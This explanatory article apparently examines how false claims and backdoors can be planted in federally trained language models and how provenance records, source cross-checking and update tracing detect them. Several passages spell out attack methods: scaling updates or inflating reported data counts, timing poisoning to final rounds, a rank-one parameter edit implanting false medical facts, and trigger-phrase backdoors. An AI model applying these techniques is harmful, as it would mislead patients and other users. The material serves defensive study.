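# Detecting planted falsehoods in federated model training: validation, source checks, threat intelligence and expert review

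## How can a false claim get into a model that many parties train together?

Federated training trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay in several places. Hospitals, banks, laboratories or phones each train a copy of the model on their own records. They send a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the server combines these changes into a new shared model. Researchers led by Brendan McMahan introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. The method has since spread to organisations that want a common model but cannot pool their records because of privacy law, contracts or military secrecy.

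The arrangement also removes a safeguard, because no central team can inspect the training files as a company's engineers can when it trains a model in one place. Only the participant, meaning the organisation or device that trains on its own data, can read that data. A dishonest participant can therefore try to teach the shared model a chosen falsehood, and so can an outsider who has gained access to an honest participant's sources. In a language model, which produces text and answers questions, the result is targeted misinformation, meaning that the model repeats the planted claim but otherwise answers as before.

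### One round of training

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a training round in five steps. The coordinator is the party that runs the process, usually through a central server.

1. The coordinator selects the participants for the round.
2. Each of them downloads the current shared model and the training program.
3. Each trains the model on its own data and works out how far the parameters have moved. That difference is its update.
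4. The coordinator collects the updates and averages them.
5. The coordinator adds the average to the old model. The next round starts from the result.

Steps 4 and 5 fit in one line, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, give as a common variant of the method:

new model = old model + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Here Δ_k is the update from participant k, n_k is the number of data points that participant trained on, and n is the total across all participants in the round. Σ means that the coordinator adds up the terms for all participants. The fractions n_k / n sum to one, so a participant with a fifth of the data has a fifth of the influence. With large language models, participants often train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The coordinator then applies the same average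 to the adapter's parameters.

Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data, and one trains on documents that falsely claim a certain drug is safe for patients with kidney failure. Let x measure how far the shared model has moved from the true answer (x = 0) to the false one (x = 1). No single number controls this in a real network, so the figures here illustrate the mechanism and can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave. If the dishonest participant's local training always moves the model all the way to 1, its update is 1 − x. Suppose the other nine have no records on the drug, so their updates leave x unchanged. After one round x is 0.1, because averaging divides the dishonest update by ten. The next round adds a tenth of the remaining distance, which brings x to 0.19. After t rounds x equals 1 − 0.9^t, which passes one half in round 7 and nine tenths in round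 22.

The outcome changes if some of the others hold contrary evidence. If three of the nine have records that each pull the model back to the true answer just as strongly, the two forces balance where 0.1 · (1 − x) = 0.3 · x, so x settles at 0.25 however long training lasts. If all nine have such records, it settles at 0.1. Dividing by ten only slows the false claim, while contradicting data at the other sites limits how far it gets. A lone participant therefore has most influence in a data void, a topic with few reliable sources.

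Honest training on other subjects may also weaken a planted claim. Wei and colleagues report experiments on image classifiers in which a tenth of the participants gave one class of pictures false labels. When the attackers stopped after the first 120 of 200 rounds, later clean training corrected most of the damage. Poisoning during the last 60 rounds did more harm to the finished model, and in some runs the effect outlasted the attack by 30 to 50 rounds. Their explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier while they train on something else. It is an open question whether a false sentence in a language model fades at the same rate, but either way, an attacker who knows when training ends can save the effort for the final rounds.

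A participant can also get around the division. If it multiplies its update by ten before sending it, it exactly cancels the factor of one tenth. If the coordinator relies on participants to report their own n_k, one of the ten could claim nine times as much data as each of the others and so get half of the total weight. The coordinator can see signs of both tricks in the numbers it receives, unless secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, hides the individual numbers.

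### A few organisations or millions of devices

The influence of one bad participant depends on how many participants there are. Avent and colleagues distinguish training among organisations, typically 2 to 100, from training across phones and other devices, which may number up to ten billion. In the device setting, the coordinator selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from a population of a million or more, so a given phone will probably take part once or never. In a round of 1,000 equally weighted phones, one poisoned phone contributes a thousandth of a single update. An attacker therefore needs to control many phones or get the same ones selected repeatedly. Wei and colleagues describe how compromised devices that are always plugged in and online are more likely to be selected when honest ones are scarce.

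An organisation takes part in nearly every round and receives each new version of the shared model, so its staff can measure how far the model has learned the false claim and adjust the next update. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an adversary who controls a single participant may have enormous impact when the participants are organisations, but may be insignificant when they are devices.

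Having few participants also helps the defender. Organisations have names, contracts and reputations, and a coordinator can ask them for records or expel them. Phones in the typical device setting have no lasting identity that the coordinator could use to contact them. Most attempts to train large language models federatedly involve a handful of known organisations, a setting where a single participant is most dangerous but also easiest to hold to account.

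### False claims, backdoors and sabotage

Attackers on shared models have different goals, so a test that catches one attack may miss another. Plain sabotage broadly lowers the model's accuracy, which ordinary accuracy tests reveal.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model classifies green cars correctly unless they have the mark. A tester who does not know the trigger can try many ordinary inputs and see nothing wrong.

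Targeted misinformation needs no trigger. Anyone who asks about the drug in the earlier example may receive the false answer, including a tester, but the tester has to guess which of many facts the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues group backdoors with all other targeted attacks, including an intermediate kind, the "semantic backdoor", in which the model learns to call every green car a bird with no mark added to the image. This grouping does little harm for image models, but for language models it obscures whether an attack needs a trigger, which matters to whoever designs the tests. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) study false content without triggers as a separate problem in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

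Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a participant's training data, and the participant's own software then computes a harmful update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly, which may involve no false documents. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because poisoned data also lead to an altered update. Inspecting documents can therefore stop only data poisoning, while checking updates might catch either.

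### Where a false claim enters, and which check stands there

The entry point furthest from the training itself is the public web. An attacker publishes a false claim and honest participants collect the page, so the attacker needs no insider or unusual access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text captured in training sets. False claims can also enter this way without anyone intending to affect a model. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. An emergency service that gathered local posts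 for training could have picked up the inflated story in good faith.

A false claim can also gain weight through public sources. If four of the ten participants collect the same false article, the claim carries four tenths of the weight from the first round, and none of the four updates stands out from the other three. Cross-referencing suits this case because it compares a claim with sources that did not take it from the same origin. Threat intelligence, which is organised information about who is spreading which claims and how, can help reviewers decide where to look.

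An intruder can plant a false claim in a participant's own files by altering documents that were sound on arrival or adding new ones. Provenance records, which show where data came from, who handled them and what changed, are meant to expose such edits. Staff are harder to guard against, because an employee or contractor with legitimate access may choose the documents, write the labels and perhaps keep the records too. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate through outside contractors who supply training examples, but add that the feasibility of this has had little study.

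The update is the last point at which a false claim can enter before the coordinator averages the updates. A participant can manipulate its own update, or an intruder can alter it on the way to the coordinator. The update is a long list of numbers, so the coordinator can't read it as it would a document. It can screen the numbers for oddities or use robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits or discards outlying ones. After averaging, the new shared model must pass a validation protocol, a fixed procedure of tests, before anyone accepts it.

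| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Check that stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Pages and posts that honest participants collect | Cross-referencing, guided by threat intelligence |
| A participant's files | Stored documents | Provenance records |
| A participant's staff | The choice of documents, labels or training settings | Provenance records that name the person, and review by a second expert |
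| The update | Parameter changes on their way to the coordinator | Screening of updates and robust aggregation |
| None: the finished average | Nothing further | Validation protocol and expert review |

Whoever controls the coordinator can also change the shared model at will, and the coordinator's own checks will not prevent it.

### How little may suffice

The clearest demonstration of a planted medical falsehood used direct edits to model parameters rather than poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited four open models, including Llama-3-8B and the medical model Meditron-7B. They changed about 1.1% of the parameters, in a single layer, and tested the method on 1,025 biomedical statements. An edited model might say that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually treats high blood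 sugar. The false claim persisted under rephrasing and appeared in longer free text, while perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same. In another test, with false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing examination, the edited Llama-3 model answered differently from the original 36% of the time.

The method is worth following, because it shows why everything else stays normal. Inside the chosen layer, a subject such as insulin takes the form of a vector k, the "key". The layer's matrix W turns it into another vector, Wk, the "value", which stands for what the model associates with the subject. The attacker computes a value v* that makes the false completion likely and replaces W by

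W + (v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys vary and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiply this new matrix by k and the result is exactly v*. Multiply it by the key of an unrelated subject and the added term nearly vanishes, provided that the two keys have little in common in the sense that C defines.

Han and colleagues worked on single models, with no averaging, but a dishonest participant could submit the same kind of edit as an update. If there were ten equal participants and their ordinary updates did not affect the value for k, averaging would move that value one tenth of the way from Wk to v*, as in the drug example. A participant that scaled its edit by ten would move it the whole way. The results are less applicable to poisoned documents, because the edit did better on every measure than ordinary further training on the false statements,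 which the researchers regard as closer to data poisoning. The measures included how reliably the claim took hold and how little it disturbed other answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The most quoted figure for the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a behaviour in a language model is 250. It comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times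 as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also further trained existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiment showed that 250 documents can implant a backdoor in a model trained in one place. It did not test whether they can implant a false belief, but press accounts tend to stretch the result. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, for example, says that fewer than 300 files are enough "to mislead" a language model. There is good reason to expect false beliefs and backdoors to behave differently. No clean document contains a backdoor's trigger phrase, so the phrase is in effect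 a perfect data void, where nothing contradicts the planted documents. A false claim has to compete with any accurate pages on its subject, which are plentiful for a well-known drug but may not exist for an obscure one.

The result has not been tested in federated training either, and nobody has published how many documents one participant would need to plant a false fact in a model that ten organisations train together. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random through the training text, whereas a dishonest participant would have all of them in its own files. They found that a backdoor needs more poisoned examples when these are packed closely together, and they suspect that the number of successive training steps on poisoned material matters. A participant could supply those steps by training on the same 250 documents in every round, but averaging with the other participants'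 updates would dilute the result each time.

Tian and Rizoiu tested false facts more directly, again with central training. They trained eight models on sentences such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France. With 1,000 such statements per country, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests. With 500 statements, two of the smallest models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. For these very well-documented facts, planting a falsehood reliably in small models therefore takes more than 500 statements. That is more than 250, but one person could still write that many in an afternoon.

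The same researchers also trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the bushfire posts. These passages made up less than 2% of the training text, but the model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 in 36 after neutral training and 3 in 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the questions did not mention arson. The results varied considerably across three repetitions of the training (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), so the exact rate is unreliable, but the poisoned model produced the claim more often than both controls every time.

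### The proposal for military alliances

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, examine this threat among allied armed forces that train a common language model without showing each other their intelligence. They discuss four dangers: leaks of secret data, partners who use the model without contributing, disruption of the model's reasoning, and the spread of misinformation. To spread misinformation, attackers mix false statements into training inputs, alter local datasets and model weights, and enlist experts to make the falsehoods credible. The poisoned updates then spread through the alliance. Warnings are lost, descriptions of an adversary become distorted, and the allies base plans on errors that none of them introduced knowingly, except the one where the attack began.

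To counter this, Lee and colleagues call for "strong validation checks, careful source reviews, and ongoing threat monitoring". These measures are sensible and cover the model, the documents and the attacker, each addressing a different row of the table above. But they get only one sentence, which does not specify the tests a model must pass, how many sources a reviewer should compare or who does the monitoring. The detailed part of the proposal concerns other matters, chiefly exercises in which attacking and defending models compete under expert supervision. This is a perspective paper with no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often the three measures would succeed.

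It also misclassifies the threat as prompt injection, which means slipping hostile instructions into the text that a finished model receives. Lee and colleagues themselves explain that prompt injection interferes with a model after deployment, whereas data poisoning tampers with training data. Yet their misinformation attack works by altering datasets and weights, which makes it data poisoning and model poisoning. A defence against prompt injection filters what users and documents feed into the running model. Such a filter can't detect a false claim that is already in the parameters when the user's question is innocent.

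### Present use and known attacks

At least one group of institutions has moved federated training of language models beyond experiments. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which look after the US nuclear arsenal, built a shared model because commercial ones often answered their specialised questions badly. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the three exchange and average parameters under a memorandum of understanding, and the datasets stay where they are. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that the team first tested the method on Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using recent scientific papers split evenly among the three sites. They have since deployed it on classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and trained models on the laboratories' proprietary data. With three equal participants,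 each update carries a third of the weight, so in the simple model of the drug claim an unopposed falsehood would pass the halfway mark in the second round. In this group, a contaminated document collection or a disloyal employee is easier to imagine than a rogue laboratory.

Medicine is at an earlier stage. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) notes that most federated work in health care has used much smaller models, and shows that participants can train adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark built on the commercial platform Sherpa.ai, found that federated training on health and finance tasks came close to training on pooled data. Both are research results, and the second promotes a product, but they suggest that cost will not keep hospitals and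 banks from training models this way for long.

Larger federated networks already train models other than language models. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes networks operated by the company Apheris, one with hospital data on more than 50,000 patients and another in which nine pharmaceutical companies train models of molecular structure. Taiwan's health ministry has launched a platform that links 16 hospitals through the ministry's own coordinating server, according to 聯合新聞網's news report *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*. These networks offer little evidence about misinformation, since a molecular model cannot repeat a false claim, but they show that the contracts, servers and habits of cooperation are in place for when their members want to train a language model.

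There is no publicly known, confirmed case of someone planting a false claim in a language model through federated training, but related incidents have been documented. In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers, which Tian and Rizoiu attribute to the selection of misleading online sources, not to training. ITPro reports that Microsoft researchers, in 60 days of email traffic, found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a brand as trustworthy. Those prompts targeted the memory of finished assistants, but they came from ordinary businesses looking for customers, which shows that a motive exists. The lack of confirmed federated cases is less reassuring than it sounds, because the coordinators, who are best placed to notice one, cannot read the data.

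## Can provenance records keep false material out of the training data?

Provenance records can show that a document has changed since an organisation collected it, and they can help investigators trace a falsehood to its source, but they can't show whether the document was true to begin with. They are also harder to trust in federated training, because each participant keeps its own records, including any participant who is cheating.

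### The chain of custody for one document

Suppose one hospital in the drug example collects a guideline on giving the drug to patients with kidney failure. If the hospital keeps full records, the guideline goes through six steps before the model trains on it.

| Step | What the hospital does | What this proves later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Saves the file with its web address, the date and the name of the person who fetched it | Where the hospital says it got the file |
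| Hash | Computes a short fingerprint of the file | Whether the file has changed since that moment |
| Signature | Signs the fingerprint with a secret key | That someone with the key vouched for this exact file |
| Log of changes | Adds an entry for every edit, conversion or new label | Which changes the staff recorded, and in what order |
| Dataset list | Enters the file's name, version and hash | That the file belongs to this version of the dataset |
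| Release | Recomputes every hash and stops if one differs | That the files released for training match the list |

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing "unsafe" to "safe" in the guideline produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number as the first. A digital signature uses two keys. The hospital keeps one secret and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the secret key produced the signature. The check shows which key was used but not who used it, so a thief who steals the secret key can also produce valid signatures.

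The log can use hashes to protect its own history:

h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t)

Here H is the hash function, e_t is the newest entry and h_(t−1) is the previous entry's hash. Altering entry 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside, such as the coordinator.

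If the guideline was already false when the hospital downloaded it, it passes all of these checks. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the same point about signed metadata. This metadata gives context about a file's origin and edits but does not establish that the content is "true".

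Hashes stop one kind of planted falsehood, which is material swapped in after a curator has approved the source. Many large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change later, for instance when a domain expires and someone else buys it. The agencies estimate that an attacker could take over enough of one such dataset to poison it for as little as $60. They advise curators to publish a hash with each item and users to discard any download that does not match. Users who do this will also discard pages whose owners have only corrected a mistake.

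### A declaration in place of the documents

The hospital can repeat all six steps at any time. The coordinator can't open the files, so it receives a declaration, which might name the sources, give the number of documents and include a hash of the dataset list. The coordinator can check the declaration's signature and notice when the list changes between rounds. It can't tell whether the files fit their description or whether the participant trained on them. A dishonest participant can therefore list sound documents and train on others, unless the coordinator demands cryptographic or hardware proof, which a later section covers.

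A declaration still has some value among organisations with contracts. A participant that has submitted the hash of its list can't rewrite the list after a falsehood comes to light, and an auditor who visits the site can recompute the hashes from the stored files. This helps little with phones, because no auditor will visit them.

The coordinator could also ask for a separate hash of each document. It would then see that four of the ten participants hold the same article. But it could also hash public documents itself and look for matches, which would show it which ones each participant reads. An intelligence service may regard that as secret. Copies that differ by a single space have different hashes, so the coordinator would not match them.

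### Strangers' text on trusted pages

A provenance record usually names the website, not the writer of each paragraph. Readers' comments under a reputable article therefore enter the dataset under the publisher's name. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how much of this text reaches pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

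P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through ordinary processing software. Extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the substituted comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, then passed 5.5% of the pages. Of the pages filtered, 28.8% met general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

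Graf and colleagues note that this is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia has in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison makes the threat look bigger than it is because it counts documents, not words, and the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. It also assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl and can post wherever a comment system exists. In a larger count from the same study, 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) let visitors post without an account. If those pages pass the filters as often as the rest, an attacker without accounts would reach about 0.03% of documents. Graf and colleagues also warn that some sites may have protections against automated posting that are not visible in stored pages, and that other developers' filters may give different results.

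The filters offer little protection against false statements, because they judge whether a page is readable and useful. They passed 5.5% of pages with the substituted comments, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. When the team had a language model rewrite pages in an encyclopaedic style, as some developers do to improve their data, gibberish survived in 1.2% of cases, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

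The team trained several models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included planted comparisons such as praise of Pfizer over Moderna. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, the largest model assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Further training on clean conversations narrowed the gap, to 53.6% for the model trained on planted text and 51.3% for the clean one. These shifts in preference between rival firms are a milder effect than getting a model to state a false medical fact.

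Common Crawl can also affect a federation whose members never download from it, because federated training of language models usually begins with an existing model, such as Llama 3 at the three nuclear laboratories. Any falsehood in that model's pretraining data reaches every participant before the first round, and the participants' records do not cover that data. The agencies advise users to ask the original developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material.

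Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text before filtering, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to find added text. To separate comments, a participant would have to record the origin of each passage instead of each page. Separating them would also remove a good deal of honest expertise, since readers' replies are the useful part of some technical and patient forums.

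### Insiders and honest mistakes

An employee with a valid key can add a false guideline and sign it, and every later check will succeed. Under the agencies' guidance, whoever changes a dataset should sign that change personally. The signature gives investigators a name afterwards and may deter some people, but it doesn't keep a false entry out unless a second person has to approve the entry before release. Sending the log's latest hash to an outsider exposes later rewriting of the log, but not an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

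Honest sources can be wrong too. An emergency service that collected the inflated arson posts during the Australian bushfires could have recorded the account, the date and the hash perfectly. A hospital could likewise keep accurate records of training on a journal article that is later retracted. The records are still useful after the event, as in a product recall. Each participant can look up the retracted article in its dataset lists and find which training rounds used it, although this doesn't remove the claim from the model.

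### Tracing damage to a group of data

An attacker who gains control of one sensor, account or supplier usually does not control the others, so poisoned items tend to share an origin. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter based on this pattern. The filter groups the training data by a recorded feature such as the device or account, trains one model with a given group and another without it, and compares the two on examples known to be sound. If the model without the group does better, the filter discards the group. Each group requires one extra round of training, which takes much less computation than testing every item separately.

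The team tested the filter on small classifiers, with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones. The dishonest devices supplied 200 of the 1,000 training points and cut accuracy by about 20%. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 the filtered model came close to one trained only on honest data. With 100 points per device, the filter stopped helping once half of the devices were dishonest. In one setting, with 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices dishonest, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The researchers warn that wrongly discarding a large honest group harms the model.

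If no trusted examples exist, the method holds back half of each group's data for testing. To judge a group, it has to remove that group's data from both the training set and the test set. In a simulation with 200 sound points and 30 false ones from a single source, removing the source from the training set alone seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because its false points were still in the test set, which made correct answers count as errors. When the researchers removed those points too, accuracy rose to 93%.

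A hospital could apply this method to its own web pages, purchased files and internal notes, but the coordinator can group data only by participant. For a single round, the coordinator can compare the average of all ten updates with the average without the suspect's update. This requires no retraining, but secure aggregation must not hide the individual updates. Over many rounds, the comparison no longer isolates the suspect's effect, because the honest participants have been training a model that the suspect already influenced. The coordinator would have to repeat the whole training without the suspect.

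The larger problem is choosing what to measure. Baracaldo and colleagues were defending against plain sabotage, but if someone planted a claim about one drug, the two models would get similar scores unless the test happened to include a question about that drug.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, avoid this problem by starting from a wrong answer that someone has already noticed. At several points during training, their system stores a compressed gradient for each training example, meaning the direction in which that example pushes the model's parameters. It then computes the direction that would push the model towards the wrong answer, and gives each example a score for how well the two directions agree:

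score(z) = Σ_t η_t · cos(g_t(z), g_t(a))

Here g_t(z) is the gradient for training example z at stored point t, g_t(a) is the gradient for the wrong answer a at the same point, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the training step size. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A data owner's score is the average score of its highest-scoring examples (32 in the main image tests), because averaging over thousands of clean examples would hide a few poisoned ones.

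Scoring individual examples handles a case in which comparing models trained with and without one participant fails. If four of the ten participants train on the same false article and nobody contradicts it, the model still learns the claim when any one of them is removed, only more slowly, so each looks harmless when tested alone. An example's score does not depend on how many copies other participants hold.

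In tests with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, the system identified more than 95% of the owners who had planted a simple image backdoor and wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of honest ones. Subtler attacks, which altered images slightly but left their labels correct, were much harder to trace. For one such attack, the system identified the culprit in half of the tests with one malicious owner, but found none of the culprits when there were four. It identified 81% of the owners who had planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews.

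Rose and colleagues tested classifiers under secure multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read. For a modest image model, preparing the stored gradients took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that actively cheat. With that protection, each trace took about three and a half minutes on a fast local network and six hours on a slow one. Participants in ordinary federated training never share the gradients for single examples, so a coordinator would have to trust the suspected participants to store them honestly.

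A different model design could allow comparisons between participants with very little extra computation. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) have each data owner train a separate module alongside a fixed public model. A routing component decides which modules handle each piece of text, and anyone running the finished model can switch a module off without retraining. They built versions with up to 37 billion parameters. They designed it so that owners could withdraw data for legal or commercial reasons, but an investigator could also switch modules off to find which one produces a false claim. If two modules were trained on the same false article, switching off either one would leave the other producing the claim, and switching modules off would not remove errors in the public model. The design also replaces federated averaging, so an existing federation could not simply add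 it.

### Official guidance and legal duties

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance the agencies published on 22 May 2025 to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides hashes and personal signatures, the guidance calls for a signed, append-only database of changes, in which staff can add entries but not overwrite them. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data. The guidance is stricter about web-crawled pages, which have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. Organisations that can't examine these pages properly should not use them until better infrastructure for trust exists.

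The guidance is much less specific about false content. It recommends fact-checking, cross-verification and source analysis, but describes filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. It also lists federated training as a privacy technique and recommends using it with secure multi-party computation, a combination that would hide the data even more thoroughly from anyone trying to check it.

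Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow set practices for managing training, validation and test data, including its collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Neither article prescribes a particular technique, such as hashes or signatures.

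These duties do not yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. While the amendment was still a proposal, the law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that it changed the timing but not the content of Articles 9 to 15. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover the allied model that Lee and colleagues discuss. It is awkward for a hospital federation, because the provider has to answer for the quality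 of data that only the participants can inspect.

### What strict record-keeping costs

An ordinary computer can hash a terabyte of data in about an hour. Keeping provenance records mainly takes staff time and storage, because someone has to manage keys, document each change and keep the earlier versions. Privacy law may also require a hospital to delete patient records after training. The hash can stay in the log, but without the file an auditor has nothing to compare it with.

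If a hospital hashes its last ten years of clinical notes today, the hashes show only that nobody has altered the notes since. The agencies suggest filling gaps in the metadata from reference data and trusted third parties, which may recover a date or an author but can't rule out an earlier edit. The hospital could leave the notes out, but it would lose much of what made it a useful participant. It could instead admit them as a separate group and compare models trained with and without them, which would require another training run.

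Strict rules also favour large publishers, which can afford signatures and formal certification, over small clinics, patient groups and local emergency services. Technical filters have a similar weakness. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that training methods meant to improve a model's performance on small groups have trouble telling legitimate examples from poisoned ones. A filter that removes unusual examples may therefore remove those from small groups, while a method that keeps them may also keep poisoned ones. For rare diseases and less widely spoken languages, the informal sources may be the only ones that contradict a planted claim. Excluding them enlarges the data void and leaves nothing to contradict a single false document with a valid signature.

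## Can comparing sources expose a false claim before training?

Comparing sources can expose a false claim if reliable, independent sources contradict it, but it helps little if no such sources exist. It tests the claim itself, so unlike a provenance record, it can catch a false guideline that carries a valid signature. However, it needs a reference that the checker already trusts, and attackers can corrupt references as well as training data. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from models trained in one place, checks on finished models' answers, or systems that search for documents when a user asks a question. The one federated experiment discussed here filtered toxic text, not falsehoods.

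### One false sentence, step by step

Han and colleagues' editing experiment used the example "Insulin treats low blood sugar". Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a patient who took it for this purpose could die. Suppose a hospital has collected an article that contains this sentence among fifty accurate ones. Automated fact-checking usually has three stages, which *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists as claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. A filter for training data also needs a rule for what to do with the result.

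A language model first splits the article into short statements that are each true or false. Splitting can remove context that a checker needs. For example, nobody can check "It treats this condition" without knowing what "it" and "this condition" refer to. The checker tested in *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact-checking, can therefore also read the full text around a statement, but it is instructed to use that text only to resolve such references, not as evidence.

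The program then rewrites the statement as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (insulin, treats, low blood sugar). It must also recognise that "low blood sugar" and "hypoglycaemia" mean the same thing. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies.

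Next, the program retrieves evidence and checks whether it supports or contradicts the statement. Many systems use a natural language inference model for this, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that a common model gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to unrelated texts as well as to real contradictions. A filter that relied on those scores would reject honest statements whenever the search returned an unrelated page.

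*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) uses four verdicts for medical claims: supported, refuted, no evidence and ambiguous, the last for cases where the retrieved passages conflict. A true-or-false verdict would not distinguish the last three. The hospital can accept supported claims, reject refuted ones and refer ambiguous ones to a person. The insulin sentence is easy to refute because any pharmacology textbook contradicts it, but the hospital still has to decide whether to discard the whole article or delete only that sentence and keep fifty others from a source that has proved unreliable.

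Claims with no evidence for or against them are harder to deal with. The *MedSNIP* checker searches again when its evidence is insufficient, for up to five rounds, but sometimes there is nothing to find. If the hospital accepts such claims, falsehoods planted in a data void go straight into training. If it refers them all, its reviewers also receive every honest statement too obscure to have evidence.

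### Knowledge graphs and documents

A knowledge graph is a database of entities and the relations between them. One that covers insulin might contain the links "insulin treats diabetes" and "insulin can cause low blood sugar". The false sentence names two entities that the graph links directly, but by a different relation, so the check has to compare relations, not just look for a link.

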